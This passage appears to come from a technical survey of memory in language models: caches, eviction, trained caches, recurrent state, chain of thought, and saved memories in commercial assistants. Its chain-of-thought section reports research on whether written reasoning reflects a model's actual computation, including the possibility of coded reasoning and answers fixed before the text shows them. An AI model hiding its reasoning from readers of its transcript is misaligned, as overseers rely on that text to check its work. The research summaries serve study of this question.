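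The ordinary models did use these entries for another purpose. In a second task, the text set *a* = 14, *b* = 18, *c* = 20 and *d* = 11, followed by the line *a* = *b* + 1. Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for that last line with entries computed from *a* = *c* + 1. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B then gave *a* as 21 in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% before the replacement. When they also hid the line *c* = 20, the model never answered 21. The entries had determined which line the model read, and the number came from that line.

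This suggests that an ordinary model relies heavily on looking back at the original text. If a server removes that text from the cache, later entries may still contain traces of it that the model can't use to answer. MEMENTO's models were trained to work without the removed blocks, which may be why their accuracy depended on the traces. Wu and Shomali's tasks are mostly artificial, though, and their adapter may have computed the answers from the entries instead of retrieving them.

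### Removing entries to save space

Most methods for shrinking a cache use eviction, which deletes entries by a fixed rule without waiting for a summary. A sliding window keeps only the latest tokens. StreamingLLM also keeps the first few, which attract a lot of attention. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and *vToken* (2026) cites a reported saving for H2O of up to half the cache, with a limited loss in predicting text. Like summarization, all of these methods have to select what to keep before the next question arrives.

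*Cache What Lasts* (2025) describes eviction by adding a switch *m*ⱼ to the attention formula, which is 1 while the entry for token *j* is in the cache and 0 afterwards:

**o**ₜ = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ⱼ) **v**ⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ᵢ)

Eviction is permanent. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that the remaining entries take over all the attention that the evicted ones would have received. If three tokens have attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the server evicts the first, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25. Nothing in the result indicates that an entry is missing, so a model that has lost the remark about peanuts will write a recipe as confidently as before.

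How much damage eviction does depends on the measure. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods on two small models with a context of 512 tokens. Even when the methods kept 384 of those tokens, only 6–28% of the generated tokens matched those produced with the full cache. This is a strict measure, because one different word early on can stop the rest of a good answer from matching. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the quality of answers about long documents, and it still fell quickly once compression went beyond a factor of two.

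Some models are designed to evict old cache entries. Olmo 3 7B, an open model that Kontonis and colleagues also trained, has 32 layers, 24 of which attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Removing blocks reduced its peak memory use by only 7–15% in most cases, because those 24 layers would have dropped the old entries anyway.

### Caches trained as stores

A cache can also be trained directly instead of being computed from a text. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one, which they call a Cartridge, to stand in for a long document that many people ask about, such as a company's annual report. It has the same form as the cache of a short prompt, but training adjusts its keys and values while the model's weights stay fixed.

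The model first generates conversations about sections of the document. Training then uses the method for distilling a prompt into weights, but adjusts the student's cache instead of its weights. The teacher's prompt is the section that the conversation is about.

On tests with documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the answer quality of a model with the text in its context while using 38.6 times less memory. The generated conversations were essential. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache only to predict the document's next token, the model could reproduce the document perfectly with a cache less than a hundredth of the usual size, but it answered other kinds of question about the document poorly. *Cartridges* also reports a test with a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The book was too long for the model's 128,000-token window,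 but a cache trained on all of it gave better translations than the first 130,000 tokens of the text did. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents and reports compression of 10 to 100 times.

Training sets a Cartridge's keys and values, as it sets weights, but the model attends to them as it would to a conversation. In general, no sequence of tokens would produce those keys and values in a forward pass, so an auditor has no transcript to read in their place. The closest substitute is the original document, which doesn't show what the training kept.

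Training a Cartridge can also harm answers to questions unrelated to its document. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this by loading a document's Cartridge and asking unrelated questions. The Cartridge disrupted the model's general knowledge and instruction following more than the full document did. In some replies, the model attributed an unrelated answer to the document or made up a quotation from it. Ordinary attention can give irrelevant keys almost no weight, but a Cartridge is trained only on questions about its document, so the training does nothing to stop its keys from drawing attention when the question is about something else.

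Laguna and colleagues found two remedies that preserved most of the benefit. One mixes a small share of general questions into the training, with the plain model as teacher. The other uses a separate program to judge whether a question concerns the document, and removes the Cartridge if it doesn't. They also tested Attention Matching, which keeps some of the document's original keys and calculates new values for them. It disturbed unrelated answers less than Cartridges but more than plain eviction, so interference increased as methods departed further from the original entries.

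### A state of fixed size

Recurrent layers avoid a growing cache altogether. In place of a list of keys and values, each head keeps one matrix *S* and updates it at every token. A simple version is

*S*ₜ = *g*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + **v**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ, with output **o**ₜ = *S*ₜ**q**ₜ

where *g*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, use updates of this general kind and take their name from the control theory in which Kalman worked. Starting from an empty matrix and writing out the updates gives

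**o**ₜ = Σⱼ (*g*ⱼ₊₁ × … × *g*ₜ)(**k**ⱼ · **q**ₜ) **v**ⱼ

As in attention, the output is a mixture of earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. But the layer stores only the total and cannot recover the separate terms.

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the matrix *S* has 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary cache needs for 64 tokens. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, some keys must overlap, and a query for one value also retrieves part of others. Old material also fades. If *g* were always 0.99, a token from 1,000 steps ago would have about 0.004% of its original weight. The layer computes *g* afresh for each token, so it can learn to preserve important material for longer, but the matrix stays the same size. Zhoubian and colleagues name the main risks of such updates as "compression loss and state interference".

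Gated Delta Networks, from 2025, reduce the interference by subtracting what the matrix currently returns for a key before writing the new value, as the fast weights described earlier do. If a user reports a peanut allergy, then corrects it to cashews, and both remarks produce the same key, the simple rule adds the two values together, while subtracting first can replace the old value with the new one. Gated DeltaNet-2 and Mamba-3, both from 2026, refine these updates further.

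Many designs combine attention and recurrent layers because attention keeps exact details and a recurrent state covers a long text without growing. Zhoubian and colleagues list Jamba (2024), which mixes Mamba layers with attention, and Samba (2024), which alternates Mamba layers with sliding-window attention. HAM (2026) supplements the recurrent state with a key-value cache and uses a measure of surprise to control what enters it. One layer of such a model can lose the exact wording of a remark while another still has it, so an experimenter who tests only one kind of layer may miss where the information is.

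### What it takes to rebuild the state

The induction works for recurrent layers too, because *S*ₜ depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to *t*. Whether a server can restore lost activations depends on how much of their history it has kept.

| What the server has lost | What it needs in order to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary key-value cache | The current transcript |
| A cache after eviction, or one from MEMENTO | Every token the network processed, including removed ones, and a record or rule for when each entry went |
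| A recurrent state | Every token since the state was last empty |
| A trained cache | The document and a new round of training, which may not give the same numbers |

In each case the server also needs the same weights, and rounding can cause small differences. If a harness has replaced old messages with a summary but kept the earlier recurrent state, the summary is not enough to rebuild that state. When a user edits a recent message, the server can return an ordinary cache to an earlier point by deleting the latest entries. A recurrent state has already mixed those tokens with the rest, so the server must start again from the first token or from a saved copy. Memory Caching, a 2026 design in Zhoubian and colleagues' list, keeps such copies.

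*KV-LTM* (2026) proposes using saved caches, one per past session, as a personal assistant's long-term memory. A cache stops being valid when the provider changes the model, the tokenizer, or the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt. The system therefore also keeps the text of every session, so that a model upgrade doesn't erase the assistant's memory, and recomputes the caches in the background. When storage runs short, it deletes caches and goes back to reading the text.

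Deleting a cache does not delete the memory if the provider keeps the text. If the user wants the assistant to forget the peanut allergy, the provider has to remove the remark from the stored text and recompute everything after it. Deleting only the remark's own cache entries would leave later entries that the network computed using the remark, and a recurrent state has no separate entries to delete. Even a full recomputation would not be enough if one of the assistant's later replies mentions the allergy.

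## Chain of thought: working memory written as text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately has to fit all its work into one forward pass. If it writes intermediate results before the answer, each new token adds another pass, and later passes can use the results already written.

### Why a written result helps

In each layer, attention reads vectors from the layer below. Attention at later positions therefore cannot read a result that first appears in the top layer, and the result can reach those positions only through the token that the model outputs. The next pass reads that token in its first layer and can work on it with the full depth of the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With *L* layers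 and *T* written tokens, the longest chain of dependent operations grows from about *L* to about *L* × (*T* + 1).

Suppose a user asks for the sum of 47, 86, 29, 53, 68, 35, 91 and 74. A model that writes running totals produces 133, 162, 215, 283, 318, 409 and 483. At each step it needs only the latest total, the next number and its place in the list. A model that answers at once has to combine all eight numbers in a single pass. It could add them in pairs, holding 133, 82, 103 and 165 at the same time, then 215 and 268, and finally 483. That takes three rounds of addition, and a list of 1,000 numbers would take ten. With written totals, each step stays about as easy as the list grows, until the list fills the context window.

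Sums are in fact easier than this for a transformer. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, and attention can mix values from many positions at once, so a few layers can in principle add a long list without going through it pair by pair. Order does matter if a conjurer keeps rearranging five numbered cups and then asks where cup 3 is. Someone who writes down the arrangement after every move can work out each new arrangement from just the previous one and the latest move. Nobody knows how to combine an arbitrarily long series of moves in a fixed number of layers, and most theorists believe it is impossible.

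Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both kinds of problem. Without written steps, accuracy on the rearrangements was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote each intermediate arrangement solved the task even with few layers. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These models could add reasonably long lists of numbers modulo 7 but did not learn the rearrangements well. Since the extra training information was the same, the benefit on the rearrangements came from reading the results back.

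Researchers had found the practical benefit some years before this theory. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) trained the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, on 200 worked long divisions. The demonstrations were sequences of commands that wrote a symbol in a cell of a grid, looked at a cell, or cleared an area used as scratch paper. The model then found the correct remainder in over 80% of new problems. An earlier transformer had scored just under 40% after training on two million questions with only their final answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-Neo had already learned from ordinary text and Recchia had labelled the position of every digit. Later in 2021, researchers at Google called such text a "scratchpad", and the term "chain of thought" followed in 2022.

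### Theorems about written steps

Theorists ask which yes-or-no problems a transformer of fixed depth could solve for inputs of any length *n* with the best possible weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the answers. A transformer that writes no intermediate steps, and whose numerical precision grows as log *n*, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that have a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of *n*. If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits per number, the limit falls to AC⁰, which is defined the same way but without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

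Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit moves as the number of written steps grows:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* cells of working memory |
| About *n* | Everything that a finite-state machine can solve, including the five cups, and some more |
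| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. Their positive results also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest, that no position attends to itself, and that the network can normalise selected parts of a vector. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions.

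The positive results come from making a transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. The transcript replaces the tape, although the transformer never erases anything.

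In a related result, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute any circuit of *T* gates by writing one gate's output at each step. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part combines them. Their transformers need only a fixed number of bits for each value, but the vectors must lengthen with the logarithm of the input length *n*, and the theorem allows a different network for each *n*.

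In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even slightly more steps add power. If CoT(*r*) stands for the problems that transformers can solve in about *r*(*n*) steps, then for any ε > 0 and any reasonable *r*(*n*) ≥ *n*,

CoT(*r*) ⊊ CoT(*r*^(1+ε))

Transformers can solve some problems in *n*^1.01 chain-of-thought steps that they cannot solve in *n*. The known translations between transformers and Turing machines are only enough to show that *r*⁹ steps solve some problems that *r* steps cannot. Le and colleagues closed most of this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If two neighbouring step limits allowed exactly the same problems to be solved, padding would show that the next pair did too, and so on until the result contradicted the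 proven separation between *r* and *r*⁹.

This theorem is proved unconditionally, whereas the claim that a single pass can't track the five cups depends on a conjecture, because nobody has proved that the problem lies outside TC⁰. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They concern inputs of unlimited length, so a commercial model with dozens of layers might still track a short series of moves without writing anything.

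### Reasoning text as state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the text a model writes shouldn't be read as an explanation of how it got its answer, even if later passes depend on that text. In the paper's analogy, a person must solve a problem on a whiteboard, but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to show how they arrived at each word, and they could write in a private code.

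Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. The board would show 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before the person writes 42. The person needs those numbers to get 42, but they don't show how to calculate it. The person could also add 10 to every entry, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the 10 before each calculation. A visitor who didn't know about the added 10 would misread every entry.

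Levy and colleagues say that only the tokens carry information between passes and that the key-value cache adds nothing to them. That is correct for an ordinary transformer with its full transcript, but not for MEMENTO, which deletes reasoning text and keeps cache entries computed from it. Levy and colleagues' argument shows that reasoning text could be misleading or coded, but not how often it is. Experiments that change the text give some idea of how often this happens.

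### Deleting, editing and rewording

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from five open models' reasoning on mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. They first removed sentences that gave the answer away, and cut the text off once it was just sufficient for a correct answer. Then they tried deleting the remaining sentences one at a time, and kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained fairly probable. On average, 18–31% of the sentences were enough.

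These figures come from ranking the sentences by how strongly each one influenced later ones inside the network. Deleting sentences in random order left 22–33%, so the ranking was only a little better than chance. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank the sentences by reading them left 31–43%. In a separate test, small probes trained on the activations predicted whether a sentence was needed with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for Gemini. The activations therefore make explicit which sentences are needed, which a reader of the text tends to miss. They are not a separate memory, because the network computes them from the problem and the text so far.

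Editing a model's chain of thought has surprisingly little effect on the final answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at five points in problems that all nine could solve. Each edit replaced the latest step with random text from Wikipedia, added a false step or an invented mathematical fact, or made one of several other changes. Each model then continued eight times. In most cases, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of the eight attempts, though the smallest model did worse. After a passage about slavery and the American constitution, one model wrote that its own problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

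Rewording all the reasoning so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though a manual check of 100 examples found the content intact. The rewording had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after a rewording the models continued in the more confident style, and only about 8% did. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22–62% less than they had originally. Von Recum and colleagues think expressions of doubt help models catch mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in a logic problem raised recovery by about 20 percentage points.

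Most answers stayed the same after a complete rewording, so these models can't have relied much on a private code in the exact choice of words. The wording did affect how carefully they continued.

An experiment by Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, helps explain the recoveries. They found 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer, and inserted a false statement that a recheck had given a different one. When they made the model answer immediately, it gave the correct answer only 32.2% of the time and the inserted answer 64.4%. When they let it keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false statement.

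The inserted text thus controlled the immediate answer, but the model could work the answer out again because the problem and the earlier reasoning were still in the window. Recovery from an edit is weak evidence that the model had ignored its reasoning text. Similarly, deleting a saved note about a peanut allergy reveals little about whether the model used the note if the original message is still there.

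### Dots instead of words

A stricter test is to replace the reasoning with tokens that contain no information about the problem. Rows of dots gave no benefit in early tests, but some recent models do better with them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

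Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values in the residual stream at the dots. With two facts, the first value was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two facts were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

To test whether the answer depended on these activations, they copied the cache entries at 100 dots from one system of equations into another. The first system's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th among the model's candidates. The copying changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the first system's answer in only 6%. The entries at the dots therefore influence the answer but are not its only source.

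Dots give the network more positions to work in, but unlike written results, they don't pass a finished result back to the first layer, so the depth stays the same. In Brauer and colleagues' equations, the values at the dots appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Someone reading the transcript can't see the work at the dots, but the server can recompute it from the question and the number of dots.

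The benefit of filler also varies a good deal. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler never helped Qwen3-235B with an arithmetic task and always helped it count variables, while only some kinds of filler helped it with multiplication. Filler never matched written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) gave frontier models up to 1,000 counting tokens and found no overall effect across its benchmarks, though repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. When a task requires many steps that depend on earlier ones, a model still has to write some of them down.

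### Answers that settle before they appear

Models also write reasoning that they don't need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B which of four options each model would eventually choose. For comparison, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, and they had another model judge whether the written reasoning had reached a conclusion.

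On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved during the reasoning. The difference between the two tests was clearer for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. For an easy question, the weights and the question itself may be enough to produce the answer, with little needed from the reasoning text.

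*When Does a Language Model Commit?* measures the same thing without a probe. At each token before a yes-or-no verdict, it calculates

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

from the probabilities that the model itself gives to the two answers. The preference counts as settled once one answer has at least about 88% of their combined probability and stays ahead until the verdict. Qwen3-4B had to say, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a reply of five short lines. Its preference settled 17–31 tokens before the verdict on average, although a stricter version of the test gave a shorter lead. It settled on wrong answers as well as right ones.

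An early preference doesn't make the rest of the text irrelevant. The model may have settled on an answer because the lines it had already written contained enough information to decide. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other answer, δ moved slightly but the verdict rarely changed, so the experiment doesn't show what fixed the answer.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models reason in abstract tokens instead of words, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026). These tokens appear in the sequence like any others, so a server can store and replay them, but a person can't read them because they have no meaning in ordinary language. Earlier work added "pause" tokens, which give a model extra positions before it answers, and "gist" tokens, whose activations stand in for a longer text.

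Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the vector from the top layer straight back in as the next input instead of drawing a token. As with a written token, computation starts again from the first layer, but the vector has much more room for information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits.

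More room alone doesn't give such a model a place for a secret choice, because without sampling or added noise, the same prompt produces the same vectors in every run. A server that loses the vectors can recompute them from the prompt and the number of steps. But there is no longer a readable record, so an auditor could reproduce the reasoning exactly and still have only numbers to inspect.

### What happens to reasoning between turns

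Within one turn, the reasoning has to stay in the window for later passes to use it. Once the model has answered, the provider or the harness decides what to do with it:

| What happens to the reasoning | Who holds it | Who can read it | What the model has on the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software drops it after the answer | Nobody, unless someone keeps a log | Whoever keeps the log | Only the messages and replies |
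| The provider stores it | The provider | The provider | The full reasoning, if the server puts it back in the window |
| The provider returns it encrypted | The client, while the provider has the key | The provider | The full reasoning, if the client sends it back |
| A summary replaces it | Whoever keeps the transcript | Anyone who can read the transcript | What the summary contains |

OpenAI advises dropping reasoning from earlier turns for gpt-oss, and Anthropic drops it for older Claude models, while recent Claude models receive it back in encrypted form. OpenAI's Codex also sends encrypted reasoning back with each request. Bolin explains that this lets customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data still benefit from earlier reasoning.

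Dropping the reasoning saves space but can lose a decision. A model that picks a Hangman word in its reasoning and doesn't mention it in the reply has no word on the next turn, which is why agents that retained their reasoning did much better at that game. The reason for a decision can also be lost. Suppose the model considered cashew butter for Monday's noodles, rejected it because of the peanut allergy, and recommended sesame paste without explanation. If the user asks on Friday why it didn't suggest cashews, a model without the old reasoning can only infer a plausible reason from the messages.

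If a provider encrypts the chain of thought and stores nothing, the client has the only lasting copy but can't read it, because only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic's server also rejects altered blocks, so the client can't correct a mistake in the reasoning. Users may see a summary, but the model continues from the full text, so the summary can leave out something that affects the next reply.

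This also makes it harder to forget something on request. If the user asks the assistant to forget the allergy, the client can delete the message that mentions it, but can't check which encrypted reasoning blocks also mention the allergy. To be safe, the client has to delete every reasoning block written after that message.

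## External stores: files, search and saved memories

If the user opens a new chat on Friday, the context window contains neither Monday's messages nor the reasoning that followed them. The assistant can still deliberately avoid peanuts if software saved information about the allergy outside the network on Monday and adds it to the new context window.

### From a remark to a stored note

The first step is to decide what to save. In the simplest method, the harness saves everything, cutting each conversation into passages of a few hundred tokens. Alternatively, a model reads the conversation and extracts short facts, such as "The user is allergic to peanuts", or keeps rewriting a single profile of the user. A passage preserves the exact wording, which would show whether the user had actually said that a sister has the allergy. A short fact is easier to find and correct, but the model has to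 predict what will matter later, as it does when summarising a transcript.

The harness also needs a way to find the note again. A keyword index lists the notes that contain each word, so it would find the allergy in response to a question about peanuts but not one about noodles. Many systems therefore use embeddings. A separate, usually small network turns each note into a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity between a query **q** and a note **n** is

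*s* = **q** · **n** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**n**‖)

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom mean anything individually. Suppose they had just three, for food, dates and health. The user's request, "Give me a noodle recipe for Friday", might become (0.8, 0.6, 0). Every vector in this example has length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For the allergy note, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

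| Stored note | Vector | Score for the user's request | Score for "food allergies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes quick noodle dishes on weekdays | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Is allergic to peanuts | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Has a dentist's appointment on Friday | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A harness that searched with the user's words and inserted only the best match would add the note about noodles, and the recipe could then contain peanuts. Inserting the best two would fix this example, but in a store of thousands of notes, dozens of others about food might score higher than the allergy note. If the model first writes its own query, "food allergies", which might become (0.8, 0, 0.6), the allergy note ranks first, as the last column shows.

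The harness then adds a line to the transcript, such as "Saved on Monday: the user is allergic to peanuts". The context window receives only these dozen or so tokens, not the vectors used in the search.

### What the model decides and what the harness does

In the first version of this lookup, the harness made every choice on Friday. In the second, the model chose the query. Some systems give the model considerably more control, as a comparison of two common designs shows:

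| Step | Automatic retrieval | A memory tool |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | The harness stores passages, or has a model extract facts | The model requests a change to a file, and the harness makes it |
| Indexing | The harness computes embeddings or a keyword index | The model chooses file names and may keep a list of contents |
| Starting a lookup | The harness searches when a message arrives | The model requests a file or a listing |
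| Choosing what to read | The harness takes the highest scores | The model picks from the listing |
| Inserting the text | The harness | The harness |

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the second design. In its example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model outputs a request to view a directory called /memories, and the developer's application returns a list of two files, one with customer-service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model then outputs a request for the guidelines, the application adds their text to the transcript, and the model continues with that text in its context window.

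The model can only request these operations. The application carries them out, and it can store the notes in a folder, a database or anything else that returns text. If the application supplied another user's directory by mistake, the model would have nothing to check the notes against. The decision to view the directory is not entirely the model's, because when a developer enables the tool, Anthropic's server adds an instruction to do so before anything else and to assume that the context window might be reset at any moment.

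### Memory in commercial assistants

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which it saved mainly when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the background process that has since taken over much of this work. It reads past chats, writes memories without a user's request, and revises them over time. For example, after a holiday, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there in July 2026.

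In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT correctly recalled facts about a user 41.5% of the time with the 2024 system, 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. Despite this large improvement, it still fails to follow preferences in more than a quarter of cases, which makes it too unreliable for someone with an allergy to depend on.

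Claude, by contrast, now saves individual topics during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes a separate search over past chats for paying users, which appears in the conversation as a tool call. Claude doesn't save health-related topics by default, so it probably wouldn't save Monday's allergy unless the user had turned on a setting for sensitive topics. A search could still find the old chat.

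Google's Gemini keeps facts that users ask it to save, and can refer to past chats. In January 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence, which can search a user's Gmail, photos and other Google services if the user connects them. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, the model may search recent emails for the booking and look for earlier restaurant reservations.

Programming agents often keep their notes in ordinary files. Anthropic's Claude Code uses both instructions that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself, such as corrections the user has made. A file called MEMORY.md indexes the model's notes. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this index, whichever is smaller, and the model opens the more detailed files when it needs them. If the model makes the index too long, the harness saves it but returns an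 error with an instruction to shorten it, because the next session won't load anything past the limit.

| Product | What the user can see | What the user must delete to remove a fact |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, any list of saved memories, and sources under some replies | The saved memory, its entry in the summary, the chats that mention it, and any copies in files or connected apps |
| Claude | Every saved topic in full, and links to past chats it has used | The topic and the original chat, separately |
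| Gemini | Saved facts, and usually a label under replies that used them | The saved fact and every chat that mentions it; the user must also disconnect any app that contains it |
| Claude Code | All of its notes, as plain text files | The relevant lines or files |

These controls don't give users a complete record of what influenced a reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary leaves things out and the sources under a reply may not include every factor. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says Gemini sometimes shows its label by mistake. Claude's list of topics is more complete, but it doesn't cover the old chats a search can reach.

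Deletion is also easy to get wrong, because the same fact may be in several places. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory that ChatGPT or Claude made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google warns that Gemini can still find information if a user disconnects an app but keeps the chats, or deletes the chats but leaves the app connected. An email deleted from Gmail may continue to affect Gemini's replies for days.

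Users can also move memories between different companies' assistants. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write out its memories word for word, so that the user can paste them into another assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes importing such a text, or a whole chat history as a ZIP file. The allergy mentioned in Monday's conversation could then affect a recipe written by another company's model, which has different weights.

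### Failures to save, find and use

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a known fault in Gemini. A user tells it, "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. The user can't tell whether the system failed to save the correction, failed to find it, or put it in the context window, where it had no effect on the answer. The developer would have to fix a different part in each case.

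*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested these steps with agents that had to act rather than answer questions. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to issue the right amount without being told again. Other tasks involved repairing computer systems and managing a calendar. A program checked that the necessary fact was nowhere in the later session or its tools, and agents without memory never succeeded on these tasks.

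The hardest tasks changed the fact in an intermediate session, so the agent needed the latest version. Success rates for GPT-4.1 mini in the three domains were:

| What the agent received from earlier sessions | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| The full transcripts, in order | 95–100% |
| A summary, rewritten after every session | 70–100% |
| A list of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 75–100% |
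| Passages found by embedding search | 35–70% |
| The list of facts plus the search results | 50–80% |

The passages about the old refund and the new one have similar meanings, so a search can return both without showing which is current. Transcripts show the order of events, while the list of facts and the summaries usually remove the old value. Adding search results to the list brought the old values back, so the combination did worse than the list alone. The summaries did better here than in the long programming tasks of Salle and colleagues, but each series had only four to six sessions, so the summaries had few chances to lose information.

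Failures to save were clearest in the computer-repair tasks. Mishra and Mishra first extracted facts with hand-written patterns for each domain, then with a language model. After the change, the fact list's success rate on computer-repair tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%, because the model missed technical details that the patterns had caught.

In 25 of 55 cases where a fact had changed, the search returned the latest value but the agent failed to act on it. The true number is probably a little lower, because the program that counted these cases missed some values that the agent had used in a different format. It is also debatable whether all of them are failures to use the memory. If the retrieved text contained two refunds and no dates, the agent had no sure way to choose between them, and the problem lay partly in how the facts were stored. Claude Code records when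 the model last changed each note, which should help.

The tests covered 23,440 sessions and also included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On facts that had changed, embedding search scored from 30% to 95% depending on the model, while methods that replaced old values scored between 70% and 100%. These models are fairly old, but a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested 13 systems on 835 items from the histories of 20 simulated users. Most items were facts, such as a user's job, and the rest were distractors for questions with a false premise or no answer in the history. They asked for a fact's current state, an earlier state and how it had changed, and repeated these questions at up to eight points as the history grew. The systems produced over 200,000 answers.

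Accuracy fell as sessions accumulated, and questions about how facts had changed were the hardest. HippoRAG-v2, a retrieval system that links facts in a graph, fell from 69.7% accuracy on current facts early in the history to 45.4% near the end, and from 33.0% to 13.4% on how facts had changed. A system could therefore correctly name a user's current and previous jobs but fail to describe the move between them.

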